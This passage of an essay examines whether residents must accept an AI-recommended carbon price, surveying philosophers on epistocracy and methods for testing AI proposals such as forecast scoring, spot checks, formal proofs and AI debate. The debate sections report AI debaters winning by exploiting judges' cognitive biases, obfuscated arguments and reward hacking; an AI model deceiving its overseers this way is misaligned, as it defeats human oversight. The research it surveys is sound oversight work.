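| After applying the minimum | 20% | 10% |

Many people also suspected that officials had taken the formula from a chatbot, because several chatbots suggested something similar when asked for an easy way to balance trade. They didn't show this, and an official could have thought of dividing a deficit by imports without help. Corinth and Veuger's objection holds whoever wrote the formula, and they didn't need to know how the author arrived at it.

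The official rationale was less helpful than the formula. Anyone who believed the chart would have thought the government had measured foreign tariffs and trade barriers, when it had only compared imports with exports. The formula also revealed the goal that America should buy no more from each country than it sells there. People could debate whether that is desirable without knowing any economics, since no pass-through figure can settle it.

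The correction did not visibly change the policy. Trump suspended most of the higher rates a week later, but probably more because of turmoil in financial markets than because of the arithmetic. A carbon price also depends on many more assumptions than the tariff formula, which had two fixed numbers. But a few assumptions may determine most of the result, as they did in Imperial College's pandemic model. If the ministry published those few, with the price that each plausible value would give, economists could check whether any were wrong, as they did with the tariffs.

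## If the AI is right, must citizens accept its policy?

Suppose every resident had good reason to believe that the AI's $100 carbon price was the best policy available. That is a large assumption, given how hard it is for laypeople to judge such advice. But even if it were true, they might have no duty to obey an AI merely because it was right. Philosophers have long argued about this in the case of human experts, and they call rule by those who know best *epistocracy*. Applied to an AI, the argument for it runs like this:

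1. Some policies are better than others, whoever chooses them.
2. The AI knows better than citizens or politicians which policies those are.
3. Whoever knows better should rule, or at least have the right to tell others what to do.

Several critics grant that there is a right answer about how much to give up for people in 2060, and that the AI has found it, but still deny that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule. A critic could also dispute either of the first two points.

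### Why knowing better may not be enough

The philosopher David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about them. He denies that this knowledge gives them authority over others, and calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietician may know what you should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to control your meals.

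Estlund thinks one person has authority over another only if every "qualified" point of view could accept some justification for it. A qualified view is, roughly, a reasonable one, and a view can be reasonable without being correct. In one of his examples, even if the Pope knew God's will, Catholic doctrine couldn't justify forcing atheists to obey it.

In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund applies this to giving economists or college graduates extra votes. A reasonable citizen could suspect that graduates have biases that outweigh the benefits of their education, and for Estlund that is enough, whether or not the suspicion is right. A miner could similarly suspect that the developer's business interests had distorted the AI's carbon price. She may be wrong, but given the experiments on flattery and shared errors, her suspicion is not unreasonable.

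Estlund believes that people can have a duty to obey democratic laws even when the laws are mistaken, because voting tends to produce better decisions than chance and doesn't require anyone to accept a ranking of citizens by wisdom. The miner could therefore have a duty to obey a mistaken carbon price that parliament passed, but no duty to obey a perfect one that an AI imposed.

Estlund's test may be too demanding, since a reasonable person could also object to democracy, perhaps because most voters know little about policy. Estlund can reply that giving everyone an equal vote is easier to justify than putting some people above others. But a voter in the minority must still obey laws that she had reasonable grounds to reject.

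Another part of his theory could even support rule by AI. Estlund thinks an authority can bind people who never agreed to it, if refusing consent would have been wrong. After a plane crash, for instance, a passenger can't refuse to help the flight attendant rescue people on the grounds that he never accepted her authority. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that this reasoning would bind people to whichever procedure best solves the moral problem, and that expert procedures may do this better than democratic ones. If climate change is such a problem and the AI has the best solution, refusing its authority might be as wrong as refusing to help after the crash. The article expresses doubt that anyone can acquire political authority this way, and acknowledges that some citizens could reasonably reject an expert procedure.

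A simpler reply to the argument for epistocracy, from *Estlund on Epistocracy*, is that the options available may depend on who is choosing. This reply doesn't rely on what reasonable people could accept. Suppose an elected parliament can choose between two carbon plans that would do 60 and 80 units of good, because people will cooperate with either. An AI that imposes its decisions meets more resistance, so its two plans would do only 40 and 50. Even if the AI picks its better plan and parliament picks its worse one, parliament's plan does more good, by 60 to 50.

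### Laws that citizens can call their own

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2020) objects to "blind deference", which she thinks citizens show whenever they must obey decisions they had no part in judging. *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* quotes her view that people should be able to identify with their laws and "endorse them as their own, instead of being coerced into blind obedience".

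Lafont calls leaving decisions to experts a shortcut. According to *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, she thinks it skips an essential part of public debate, which is justifying policies to the people who must comply with them. She makes the same objection to binding decisions by randomly selected citizens, because everyone else must defer to them. A ministry therefore couldn't satisfy her by having a jury of 100 randomly selected residents approve the AI's carbon price.

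*Public Conception of Political Authority* makes a related distinction between officials who act "for us" and those who act "in our name". On this account, rules are ours only if they reflect our perspective, and we are then responsible for them. An AI could act for residents by choosing the price that benefits them most, but it would act in their name only if its trade-offs between jobs, fuel bills and future people reflected their perspective.

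Critics can object that citizens routinely defer to others. Hardly anyone checks the safety standards for bridges, and the losers of an election obey the winner's laws without endorsing them. If democracy required every citizen to understand and approve every law, no country would be democratic. Lafont's essay therefore distinguishes political, reflective and informational deference, and elsewhere Lafont calls the proper role of experts in a democracy a difficult question.

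In the carbon case, residents can separate information from political decisions. They can accept an AI's forecast of how much driving will fall and still decide for themselves whether that fall is worth $100 a tonne. This becomes impossible if the policy depends on so many forecasts that only the AI can combine them. Residents would then know what each part of the plan is for, but not why the plan is better than the alternatives.

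*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that superintelligence would make this worse. Citizens give their rulers authority conditionally and can withdraw it. But if people believed that an AI was wiser than all of them, no one would seem qualified to overrule it, so in practice they could no longer withdraw its authority, even if they formally kept the right to. The paper supports using AI to help people discover what they collectively think, but not making the AI's findings binding. It may underestimate how readily people ignore experts, as Americans do even when economists agree.

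### The case for following the AI

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave perhaps the best argument on the other side. It concerns practical authority, which is about what people should do, rather than theoretical authority, which is about what they should believe. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* gives the example of the Pope, who has both kinds for Catholics. Raz held that someone has practical authority over you if following their instructions would help you act on the reasons that already apply to you better than your own judgement would. So if a resident already has good reason to cut her emissions fairly and cheaply, and would do this better by following the AI, the AI has a claim to her obedience.

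On Raz's account, an authority's instruction replaces some of your own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. Deferring in this way can lead to more correct answers, though it may sound servile. Suppose a resident and an AI independently answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and she gets 60 right while it gets 90 right. They will typically disagree on 42 questions, of which the AI is right about 36 and she is right about 6. If she overrules it on a third of these, without knowing which ones it got wrong, she will typically reject 12 correct answers and fix 2 wrong ones. She will then score 80, compared with 90 if she had always deferred. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes how such a "track-record" argument could support letting an AI's conclusions replace a person's own.

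Raz's theory limits the AI's authority to some people and some matters. An energy economist may do better by trusting her own calculations. The driver who knows that her village has no bus should not defer to an AI that assumes there is one. Raz also allowed that on some matters, deciding for ourselves is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a spouse is presumably one of them, but people disagree about whether setting a country's carbon price is another.

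*Authority and Expertise* accepts that obeying an expert can make up for people's own unreliability, but only if it doesn't raise very similar problems. People who can't judge carbon policies may be just as bad at judging which AI to obey, or when a question is beyond its competence. If one system recommends a carbon price of $60 and another recommends $140, telling people to follow the AI doesn't help them choose between the two. This objection is less abstract than Estlund's, and better evidence about AI systems could partly answer it.

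*Political Authority and Expertise* quotes another critic of Raz: "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable". On this view, an instruction can replace my own reasons only if the person giving it is entitled to hold me accountable for disobeying. A parliament may have that standing, but it is hard to see how an AI could get it just by being right.

According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Jason Brennan defends epistocracy while agreeing with Estlund that expertise alone doesn't justify power over others. But he thinks ignorance can disqualify people from having such power. Jurors wrong a defendant if they sleep through the evidence and then convict, and Brennan thinks ignorant or irrational voters likewise wrong the people who must live under their choices. He concludes that excluding such voters would be less unjust than letting everyone vote. He has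 also considered giving more weight to the votes of competent people.

Brennan's argument could justify taking power from incompetent voters, but it doesn't show that an AI should receive it. One of his proposals, an epistocratic veto, would let a body chosen for its competence block laws but not make them. Goldstein argues in *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem* that critics should also consider how a veto would change everyone else's behaviour. If an AI had the veto, a party might promise to abolish fuel tax, then let the AI block the change and take the blame.

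Instrumentalists, who judge a procedure only by its results, point out that refusing a better policy also harms people. Suppose an AI's plan would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, but parliament rejects it because an AI wrote it, then takes five years to find an equally good one. About 5,000 people die whom the AI's plan would have saved. Many of them may live abroad, and some may not have been born when parliament rejected the plan, so they had no vote on the delay. Estlund's test protects taxpayers from having a policy forced on them, but it doesn't protect the people who die because of the delay.

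If an AI's plan would save 5,000 lives, that is a powerful reason to adopt it. Voters who know this may do wrong by rejecting the plan, just as they would if a minister or a charity had written it. It doesn't follow that the AI may impose the plan on them. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) accepts that a good enough end could justify undemocratic means, but not if less objectionable means would work about as well. Even when undemocratic means are justified, he thinks, some of the moral objection to them remains. A parliament could adopt the AI's plan by an ordinary vote, so imposing it would be hard to justify on these terms except in an emergency.

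Danaher rejects pure instrumentalism because it could allow courts to treat witnesses cruelly if this made verdicts more accurate. He also thinks a fair procedure shouldn't count as legitimate if it clearly leads to terrible results. He favours a mixed view, which requires weighing the benefits of an AI's policy against the loss of participation and understanding.

### Governing with systems that people cannot follow

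Danaher based his "threat of algocracy" on Estlund's argument about experts. He reasons that people must be able to take part in and understand the procedures that govern them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts goods on any free shelf. The workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's help. Danaher thinks that when the state uses a system to coerce people, they must be able to examine the factors that produce its results, not just know its general purpose. Residents who know only that an AI designed the carbon price to cut emissions cheaply are in much the same position as the workers.

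Danaher doesn't want to abolish such systems, because they can do a lot of good and might be less biased than officials. But he finds no easy way to keep people involved. Human reviewers would become a new elite whom everyone else had to trust. Giving citizens their own AI assistants might not help much either. He cites chess teams that combined humans and computers, where top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. A citizen who just agreed with her assistant would still be as dependent on AI as before.

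*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, the reply to Danaher about opacity, adds that algorithms don't seem to owe the public the duties that human officials do. Philosophers therefore can't simply judge algorithmic rule by standards of legitimacy designed for human government. This matters less as long as ministers are the ones who adopt an AI's proposals, because they still have those duties.

Reuben Binns starts from the fact that people disagree about what counts as a good reason. A bank may defend refusing a loan by showing that its algorithm is accurate, while the applicant thinks it unfair to judge her by what similar people did. Binns argues that whoever uses an algorithm must justify it by principles that all reasonable people could accept, an idea known as public reason. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk objects that this makes citizens passive recipients of justifications. She would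 let officials give controversial and even partisan reasons, as long as citizens can challenge those reasons and hold the officials to account.

A carbon price needs a discount rate, which reflects how much weight it gives future people. If reasonable people disagree about the right rate, it is hard to see how any rate could pass Binns's test. Pamuk's approach, by contrast, allows a government to choose a rate, defend it in public and risk losing the next election over it, with the drawback that people in 2060 can't vote in that election.

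Lazar asks what any exercise of power is for, how it works and who has the right to use it. He argues that power over a political community must also be public, meaning that a reasonably competent citizen could find out whether officials are using it properly. In one example, a town's computer secretly picks 100 residents to enforce the litter laws and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you can't tell whether he has any authority, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him that authority.

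Lazar's standard doesn't require every resident to understand the carbon model. A resident should be able to find out who asked for the proposal, what limits they set, and whether the same rules applied to everyone. But according to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar also wants those who govern by algorithm to show that the system can make the right decisions for the right reasons. That is difficult if the AI's explanations may not reflect how it reached its decisions.

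One could object that a government may be legitimate even if nobody can tell. An honest vote count, for example, is still honest if a fire later destroys the ballots. Lazar answers this objection for at least one part of legitimacy, whether people relate to one another as equals. He thinks people who can't tell whether their rulers treat them as equals don't have equal relations with those rulers. This seems right for a lasting system of government, though perhaps not for a single decision.

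### When the AI outperforms every human

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a superintelligent AI ruler would fail two standard tests of legitimacy. John Rawls required reasons that citizens can understand and reasonably endorse, which such an AI might be unable to give. Jürgen Habermas based legitimacy on discussion among the people affected, and the paper says that an AI doesn't take part in human communication at all. That claim is open to doubt, since people already discuss politics with chatbots. A better objection might be that the AI doesn't have to live under the policy, which many participants in the Global Dialogues surveys also gave as a reason for leaving decisions to humans.

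The paper also considers Hélène Landemore's argument that a diverse group thinking together can make better decisions than any individual expert. Her argument depends on everyone involved thinking in broadly the same way, and nobody has shown whether it holds when the group is compared with an AI whose abilities differ in kind from people's. Those who defend democracy on the grounds that groups decide well may therefore need another argument for it.

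*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues that the most popular objections to rule by experts don't apply to an AI that decides better than any humans, individually or together. For example, giving graduates extra votes would favour the social groups that most of them come from, but an AI doesn't belong to any social group. The article's own objection is that a people under AI rule couldn't build up a record of moral achievement. If they abolished slavery on an AI's orders, they would only have obeyed, so abolition wouldn't be their achievement in the way it would be if they had debated it and decided for themselves. This is a real loss, but it hardly seems to justify keeping slavery for another ten years while the country debated it.

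Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask who should decide the values that AI systems follow. They think the best argument for letting the public decide, and not only experts, is that experts' choices could illegitimately coerce people. The argument holds only if an AI's values coerce its users, the coercion is illegitimate, and a democratic process can justify it when experts can't. Whether a chatbot's values coerce its users is debatable, since they can usually stop using it. A carbon price does coerce people, because the state penalises those who don't pay, so the argument is stronger for policy than for chatbots.

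The people who control the AI may be the real rulers. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) accepts that AI could make laws more consistent, which might strengthen the rule of law, but warns that AI enforcement could give developers or authoritarian governments unprecedented power. It also argues that rules which are neither general nor public are arbitrary power rather than law. An AI that used secret criteria to set a different carbon price for every household would be exercising arbitrary power, even if each price were optimal.

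### Citizens choose the ends and the AI chooses the means

Thomas Christiano proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of policy, while politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. He thinks citizens are still in charge as long as the others faithfully pursue those aims. An AI might seem to fit in easily, since voters could decide to limit climate damage at the lowest cost and the AI could calculate the carbon price. This would meet much of Estlund's objection, because nobody would claim to know better than the voters what they should want. It would also give residents an aim they could endorse as their own.

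But aims like this leave many value judgements to whoever chooses the means. Suppose the AI sets the carbon price equal to the damage that a tonne of carbon dioxide will do, and everyone agrees that this will be $300 in 2060. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, that damage counts as about $214 in 2026, and at 4 per cent it counts as about $79. A price of $100 corresponds to a rate of about 3.3 per cent. Choosing the rate involves an ethical judgement that voters who asked for the lowest cost have not made, and they may not know that someone else has made it.

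"Lowest cost" is just as ambiguous when applied to the present. In the village of ten, equal dividends leave three people worse off, and giving all the revenue to the poor half leaves five worse off. Total gains equal total losses under both plans, so neither costs less in dollars. Giving everything to the poor half is clearly better if a dollar counts twice as much for a poor resident as for a better-off one, but equal dividends are better if the aim is to have as few losers as possible. A programmer might treat either choice as a technical setting.

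People may also change their aims once they see what achieving them requires. Voters who chose a strict emissions target might accept a looser one if they learned that the strict one would close three mining towns. If the AI only reports the best way to meet the original target, they will not have the chance to reconsider.

Pamuk's proposal would help here, because she wants officials to justify what an algorithm is designed to maximise, how well it does so, and who gains and loses. Parliament could then vote on the discount rate and on how much extra weight to give the poor, and the AI could recalculate the price. But a large model contains far more value judgements than any parliament could debate, so someone has to decide which ones to put to a vote. If the AI draws up the list, it keeps some of the power that the division of labour was supposed to leave with citizens. The compromise is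 much more convincing if citizens settle the few judgements that change the price most than if they choose only a vague goal.

### Does a vote in parliament settle the matter?

An elected parliament has the authority that an AI lacks, because voters chose its members and can replace them. If parliament passes the carbon price, the AI's part may seem no more troubling than that of a civil servant who suggested the policy, although parliament may have had little real choice.

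Lazar compares giving someone power with other kinds of consent, such as consent to medical treatment or sex, which is doubtful if the person doesn't know what they are agreeing to. Members who approve a price of $100 may not know that it depends on a discount rate of 3.3 per cent, but the ministry could tell them. They don't need to understand every equation to give informed approval, just as a patient can agree to an operation without being a surgeon.

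Whoever decides what parliament votes on also has a power that better information doesn't remove. In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed how much a proposer can gain when others can only accept or reject. Suppose there is no carbon price now, the typical member wants $40, and members like a price less the further it is from their ideal. If members can amend the proposal, they will choose $40. If they can only say yes or no, a majority will freely vote for $79, almost twice what the typical member wants, because $79 is $39 too high for that member and zero is $40 too low.

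The order of votes can matter too. Suppose three equal groups in parliament rank the options like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Carbon price | Heat-pump subsidy | Ban on petrol cars |
| B | Heat-pump subsidy | Ban on petrol cars | Carbon price |
| C | Ban on petrol cars | Carbon price | Heat-pump subsidy |

Two of the three groups prefer the carbon price to the subsidy, two prefer the subsidy to the ban, and two prefer the ban to the carbon price. If parliament first chooses between the subsidy and the ban, the subsidy wins and then loses to the carbon price. If it first chooses between the carbon price and the ban, the ban wins and then loses to the subsidy. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result. Parliaments aren't usually split so neatly, but an AI that predicts members' preferences well could find cases where they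 are.

Ministers and civil servants have always been able to choose which policy options to present, so an AI's ability to do the same can't be a reason to reject only AI proposals. The usual protection is that an opposition party can write its own plan and explain what the government left out. That works less well if the opposition asks a similar model and gets a similar answer. The protection works better if parliament can require several different plans and amend any of them.

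Routine approval is harder to prevent with rules. Parliaments already pass much technical law that most members haven't read, and few people think building codes are illegitimate for that reason. Members can leave such matters to officials because they can intervene, and sometimes do. With an AI, members could lose this ability while keeping the formal power to intervene. After approving 50 successful proposals, they might no longer have staff who could write an alternative. Danaher doubts that citizens or courts would have the confidence to challenge the experts who explained an algorithm to them, and members of parliament might be no more confident.

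A high approval rate doesn't prove that this has happened. A better test is whether a majority that wanted $60 could get a workable bill for it within a few months. If it could, the members' vote for $100 was a real decision, and residents have the same duty to pay as under any other tax. If it couldn't, the vote adds much less to the AI's recommendation. Residents might still have reason to pay, because refusing would weaken a parliament they need for other purposes, but they could fairly demand that someone else write the next proposal.

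## How can a proposal be tested without following its reasoning?

A parliament free to reject an AI's proposed carbon price still needs grounds for its decision. It can test the proposal without following the reasoning behind it, by checking whether the system's forecasts come true, whether its calculations are right, whether a rival system can find a flaw, and whether the policy works in a few towns. These tests catch different mistakes, and a ministry can start with the least expensive ones.

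### Scoring forecasts

A system builds a track record by publishing dated predictions, each with a probability, which someone later compares with events. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a system makes three predictions for the coming year:

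| Prediction | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol sales will fall | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Inflation will exceed 3 per cent | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| Heat-pump sales will rise by a fifth | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

Its score is 0.49 ÷ 3, or about 0.16. A perfect score is 0, and always answering "50 per cent" gives 0.25. *AI World Cup 2026* (2026) notes that such scores reward honest statements of uncertainty. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says so can expect a score of 0.21, while one who claims it is certain can expect 0.30.

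Scores are comparable only between systems that answer the same questions, because a system that predicted only sunrises would get a perfect score of 0. The developer must also publish every forecast before the event, or it could show only the successes. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, keeps a public archive of this kind. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists predictions by three companies' systems with their reasons and, where known, the outcomes.

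AI systems have recently caught up with very good human forecasters, at least on short-term questions. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The best-known comparison uses ForecastBench, a regularly updated question set. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives earlier ForecastBench Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.096 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and about 0.121 for the general public. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

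Under that wording, there could still be a real difference that is too small to show up in the data. The institute has to extrapolate because it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It plans a new round this autumn. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute concedes that its comparison grows less reliable with time. In a separate tournament that Metaculus ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026, professional forecasters still beat the bots. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, likens the recent contests to exhibition matches.

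Some systems may also be copying market prices. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the market price. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) calculates that by 11 August no entrant, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that none of four leading models had a better Brier score than the betting market. No market sets odds on what a carbon dividend would do to a particular mining town, so a system could not predict those effects by copying a price.

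### How much does a clean record prove?

Some tests have only two outcomes, success or failure, such as checking whether the tax office paid a household the right dividend. If a system fails in a fraction *f* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A system that fails in 5 per cent of cases would therefore have only about a 4.6 per cent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of getting through 60 cases without a failure.

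After *n* cases without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The bound is about 5 per cent after 60 such cases and about 1 per cent after 300.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the one that matters. If the model does badly in cold weather, 60 towns that all had a mild winter are closer to one case than to 60. Large reforms are also rare. A country that adopted one AI-proposed tax reform a year would need 60 years to support a claim of "under 5 per cent", and developers replace their models far sooner.

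### From short questions to a large reform

Tournament questions are mostly about what will happen, but a government needs to know what would happen if it changed a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AIs were still behind the best humans.

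Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what a policy causes. A parliament that passes a carbon price probably also builds railways, so emissions might fall in countries that pass a carbon price even if the price itself has no effect.

*From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) uses sales data to demonstrate the problem. Suppose a shop raises the price of ice cream whenever the weather is hot. A model can forecast the shop's sales accurately and still wrongly estimate that higher prices don't put customers off. In the experiments, when prices responded to demand in this way, more data improved the models' forecasts but not their estimates of what a price change would do. Accurate forecasts of petrol sales may therefore be poor evidence that an AI's proposed carbon price would have the effect it predicts.

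Researchers have begun testing causal forecasts in computer games, which they can replay with one thing changed. In a pilot for *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts became much less accurate when it had to assume that a simulated country had become a republic. Adding an "if" clause that changed nothing barely affected accuracy, so the wording alone did not cause the drop.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested whether language models could use economists' published plans to predict the results of real experiments. Those results came out after the models' training data ended. The errors were small, and the models' ranges contained the true result about as often as they were supposed to. But a planned experiment usually changes one thing for a limited group, so its effects are easier to predict than those of a tax on everyone.

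A realistic simulation of the public isn't enough to test a proposal either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared models' predictions with the results of 11 climate interventions tested on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Models that predicted individuals' answers about equally well differed more in how well they predicted an intervention's effect. Choosing the instructions that gave the most realistic answers made the predicted effects less accurate. A ministry could therefore simulate taxpayers realistically and still mispredict how real taxpayers would respond to a proposed tax.

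Long-term forecasts are almost untested. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that most questions settled so far had the shortest time horizons. People become less accurate the further ahead they forecast. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead did only about as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. An AI forecaster described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gave a 7 per cent chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The estimate may be sensible, but nobody can score it for years.

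### Recomputing the parts

A ministry can also split the proposal into claims and give each to an independent team that hasn't seen the AI's answer. Statisticians could recalculate household bills from survey data while economists estimate how much less people would drive. The teams should then vary the assumptions to see which ones the recommendation depends on.

Suppose the AI prefers the carbon charge because it would cut emissions by 12 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for a heat-pump subsidy. It got the 12 per cent by assuming that the charge covers 80 per cent of emissions and reduces those by 15 per cent. If the charge covers only 60 per cent of emissions, the cut is 9 per cent. If covered emissions fall by only 10 per cent, the cut is 8 per cent. Either cut is still larger than the subsidy's. But if both assumptions are wrong by these amounts, the cut is only 6 per cent, which is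 smaller than the subsidy's, and a team that varied one assumption at a time would not discover this.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when random spot checks are enough to test a report with too many calculations to redo. In the paper's scheme, a person checks randomly chosen details, accepts the claim after a number of passes fixed in advance, and rejects it at the first failure. Because the choice is random, the AI can't prepare only the details that will be checked.

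If one calculation in 20 is wrong, 60 random checks will find an error about 95 per cent of the time. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, they will find it about 6 per cent of the time, even though that error could determine the whole result. More checks also create more false alarms. A checker who wrongly fails 1 per cent of correct calculations would reject a flawless report about 45 per cent of the time after 60 checks. Having a second person repeat each failed check would prevent most of these rejections.

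Splitting up an argument can make it harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and combining those verdicts gave unreliable results. Checking what is in a proposal also won't show what is missing from it, since a plan could have every figure correct and still leave out the villages with no bus.

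### What a formal proof can certify

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules. The check is exact even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. An AI could prove that the formula in the bill always pays out exactly what the charge raises, or that nobody with below-average emissions loses money.

Such a proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises. It can't show that average emissions are 8 tonnes, that drivers will respond as the model assumes, or that the next parliament will keep paying the dividend, all of which need empirical evidence.

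The formal statement may also fail to match the claim people care about, a problem Zhang and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work. Suppose a government promises a dividend to "every resident", but the formal version defines a resident as a registered taxpayer. The proof would be valid even though children would get nothing. Officials can leave the proof to the machine, but someone has to read the theorem and its definitions to check that they match the promise.

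### Making two AIs argue

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using one AI to find the flaws in another's answer. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each system is trained only to win. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person who asks two AIs where to go on holiday and judges their debate. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of passports or hear every argument about both places, because each AI chose its strongest objection to the other's case.

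A debate can also reduce a large calculation to one that a person can check. Suppose an AI states how much the carbon charge would raise from a million households, and its opponent says the total is wrong. The first AI must then give a total for each half of the households, and the opponent says which half contains the mistake. They split that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single household, whose bill the judge can work out by hand.

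The 2018 experiment was much simpler. Two AIs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a program that saw only six pixels. This raised the program's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. Language models have since made it possible to test debate in words.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about stories they hadn't read. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time without help, 78 per cent after questioning a single AI adviser, and 88 per cent after a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48, 54 and 76 per cent. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. A ministry's chatbot that defends its own carbon plan is a single adviser, so these results are a reason to have an opponent argue against the plan.

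Part of the benefit probably came from the verified quotations from the story that debaters could show judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates without hidden texts, on little-known scientific and technological developments such as "mirror life". The table shows how often some of the judges chose the correct statement from a pair. An asterisk marks a change small enough to be due to chance.

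| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A group of people, with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9%* |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People who read a debate improved, while those who questioned a single adviser did not. The debate readers had started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and they still chose the wrong statement about four times in ten. This gain is far too small to settle whether a country should adopt a tax. Discussing the debate in groups afterwards did not help further.

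Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate improved a weaker AI's judgement of code and logic puzzles in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, which suggests that a ministry could start with one before trying a full debate. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

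Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, padding, fallacies or anchoring (fixing the reader's attention on an early claim). These tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so the average trick may have a smaller effect. But a system trained to win would look for the tricks that work. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) predicts that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

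A dishonest debater may also win by making a complicated argument. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which one side defends a false answer with a chain of reasoning too long for the other to rebut briefly. Several hundred pages of carbon modelling could easily contain such a chain. If both systems share a false belief, as similar models often do, neither will challenge it.

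The experiments all used questions with known answers. A debate about how many households would gain from the dividend could work similarly, but a verdict on how much weight to give people living in 2060 would only be the judge's opinion.

### A staged trial of the carbon dividend

None of these methods shows how residents will respond to a real charge, so the government has to charge some of them to find out. In this hypothetical design, the first charge covers only heating and driving, which produce half of the average resident's 8 tonnes of emissions. At $100 a tonne, the average resident pays $400 and receives $400. Officials read heating meters and car odometers, so nobody can avoid the charge by buying petrol in the next district.

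Before the trial, the AI and the ministry's economists publish their predictions. The AI predicts that heating and driving emissions will fall by 8 per cent over two years, and gives a 90 per cent chance that the fall will be at least 5 per cent. A public lottery then divides 60 similar districts into 30 that pay the charge and 30 that don't. If ministers chose the districts, they might pick those with good bus services, and any fall in emissions due to the buses would be wrongly attributed to the charge.

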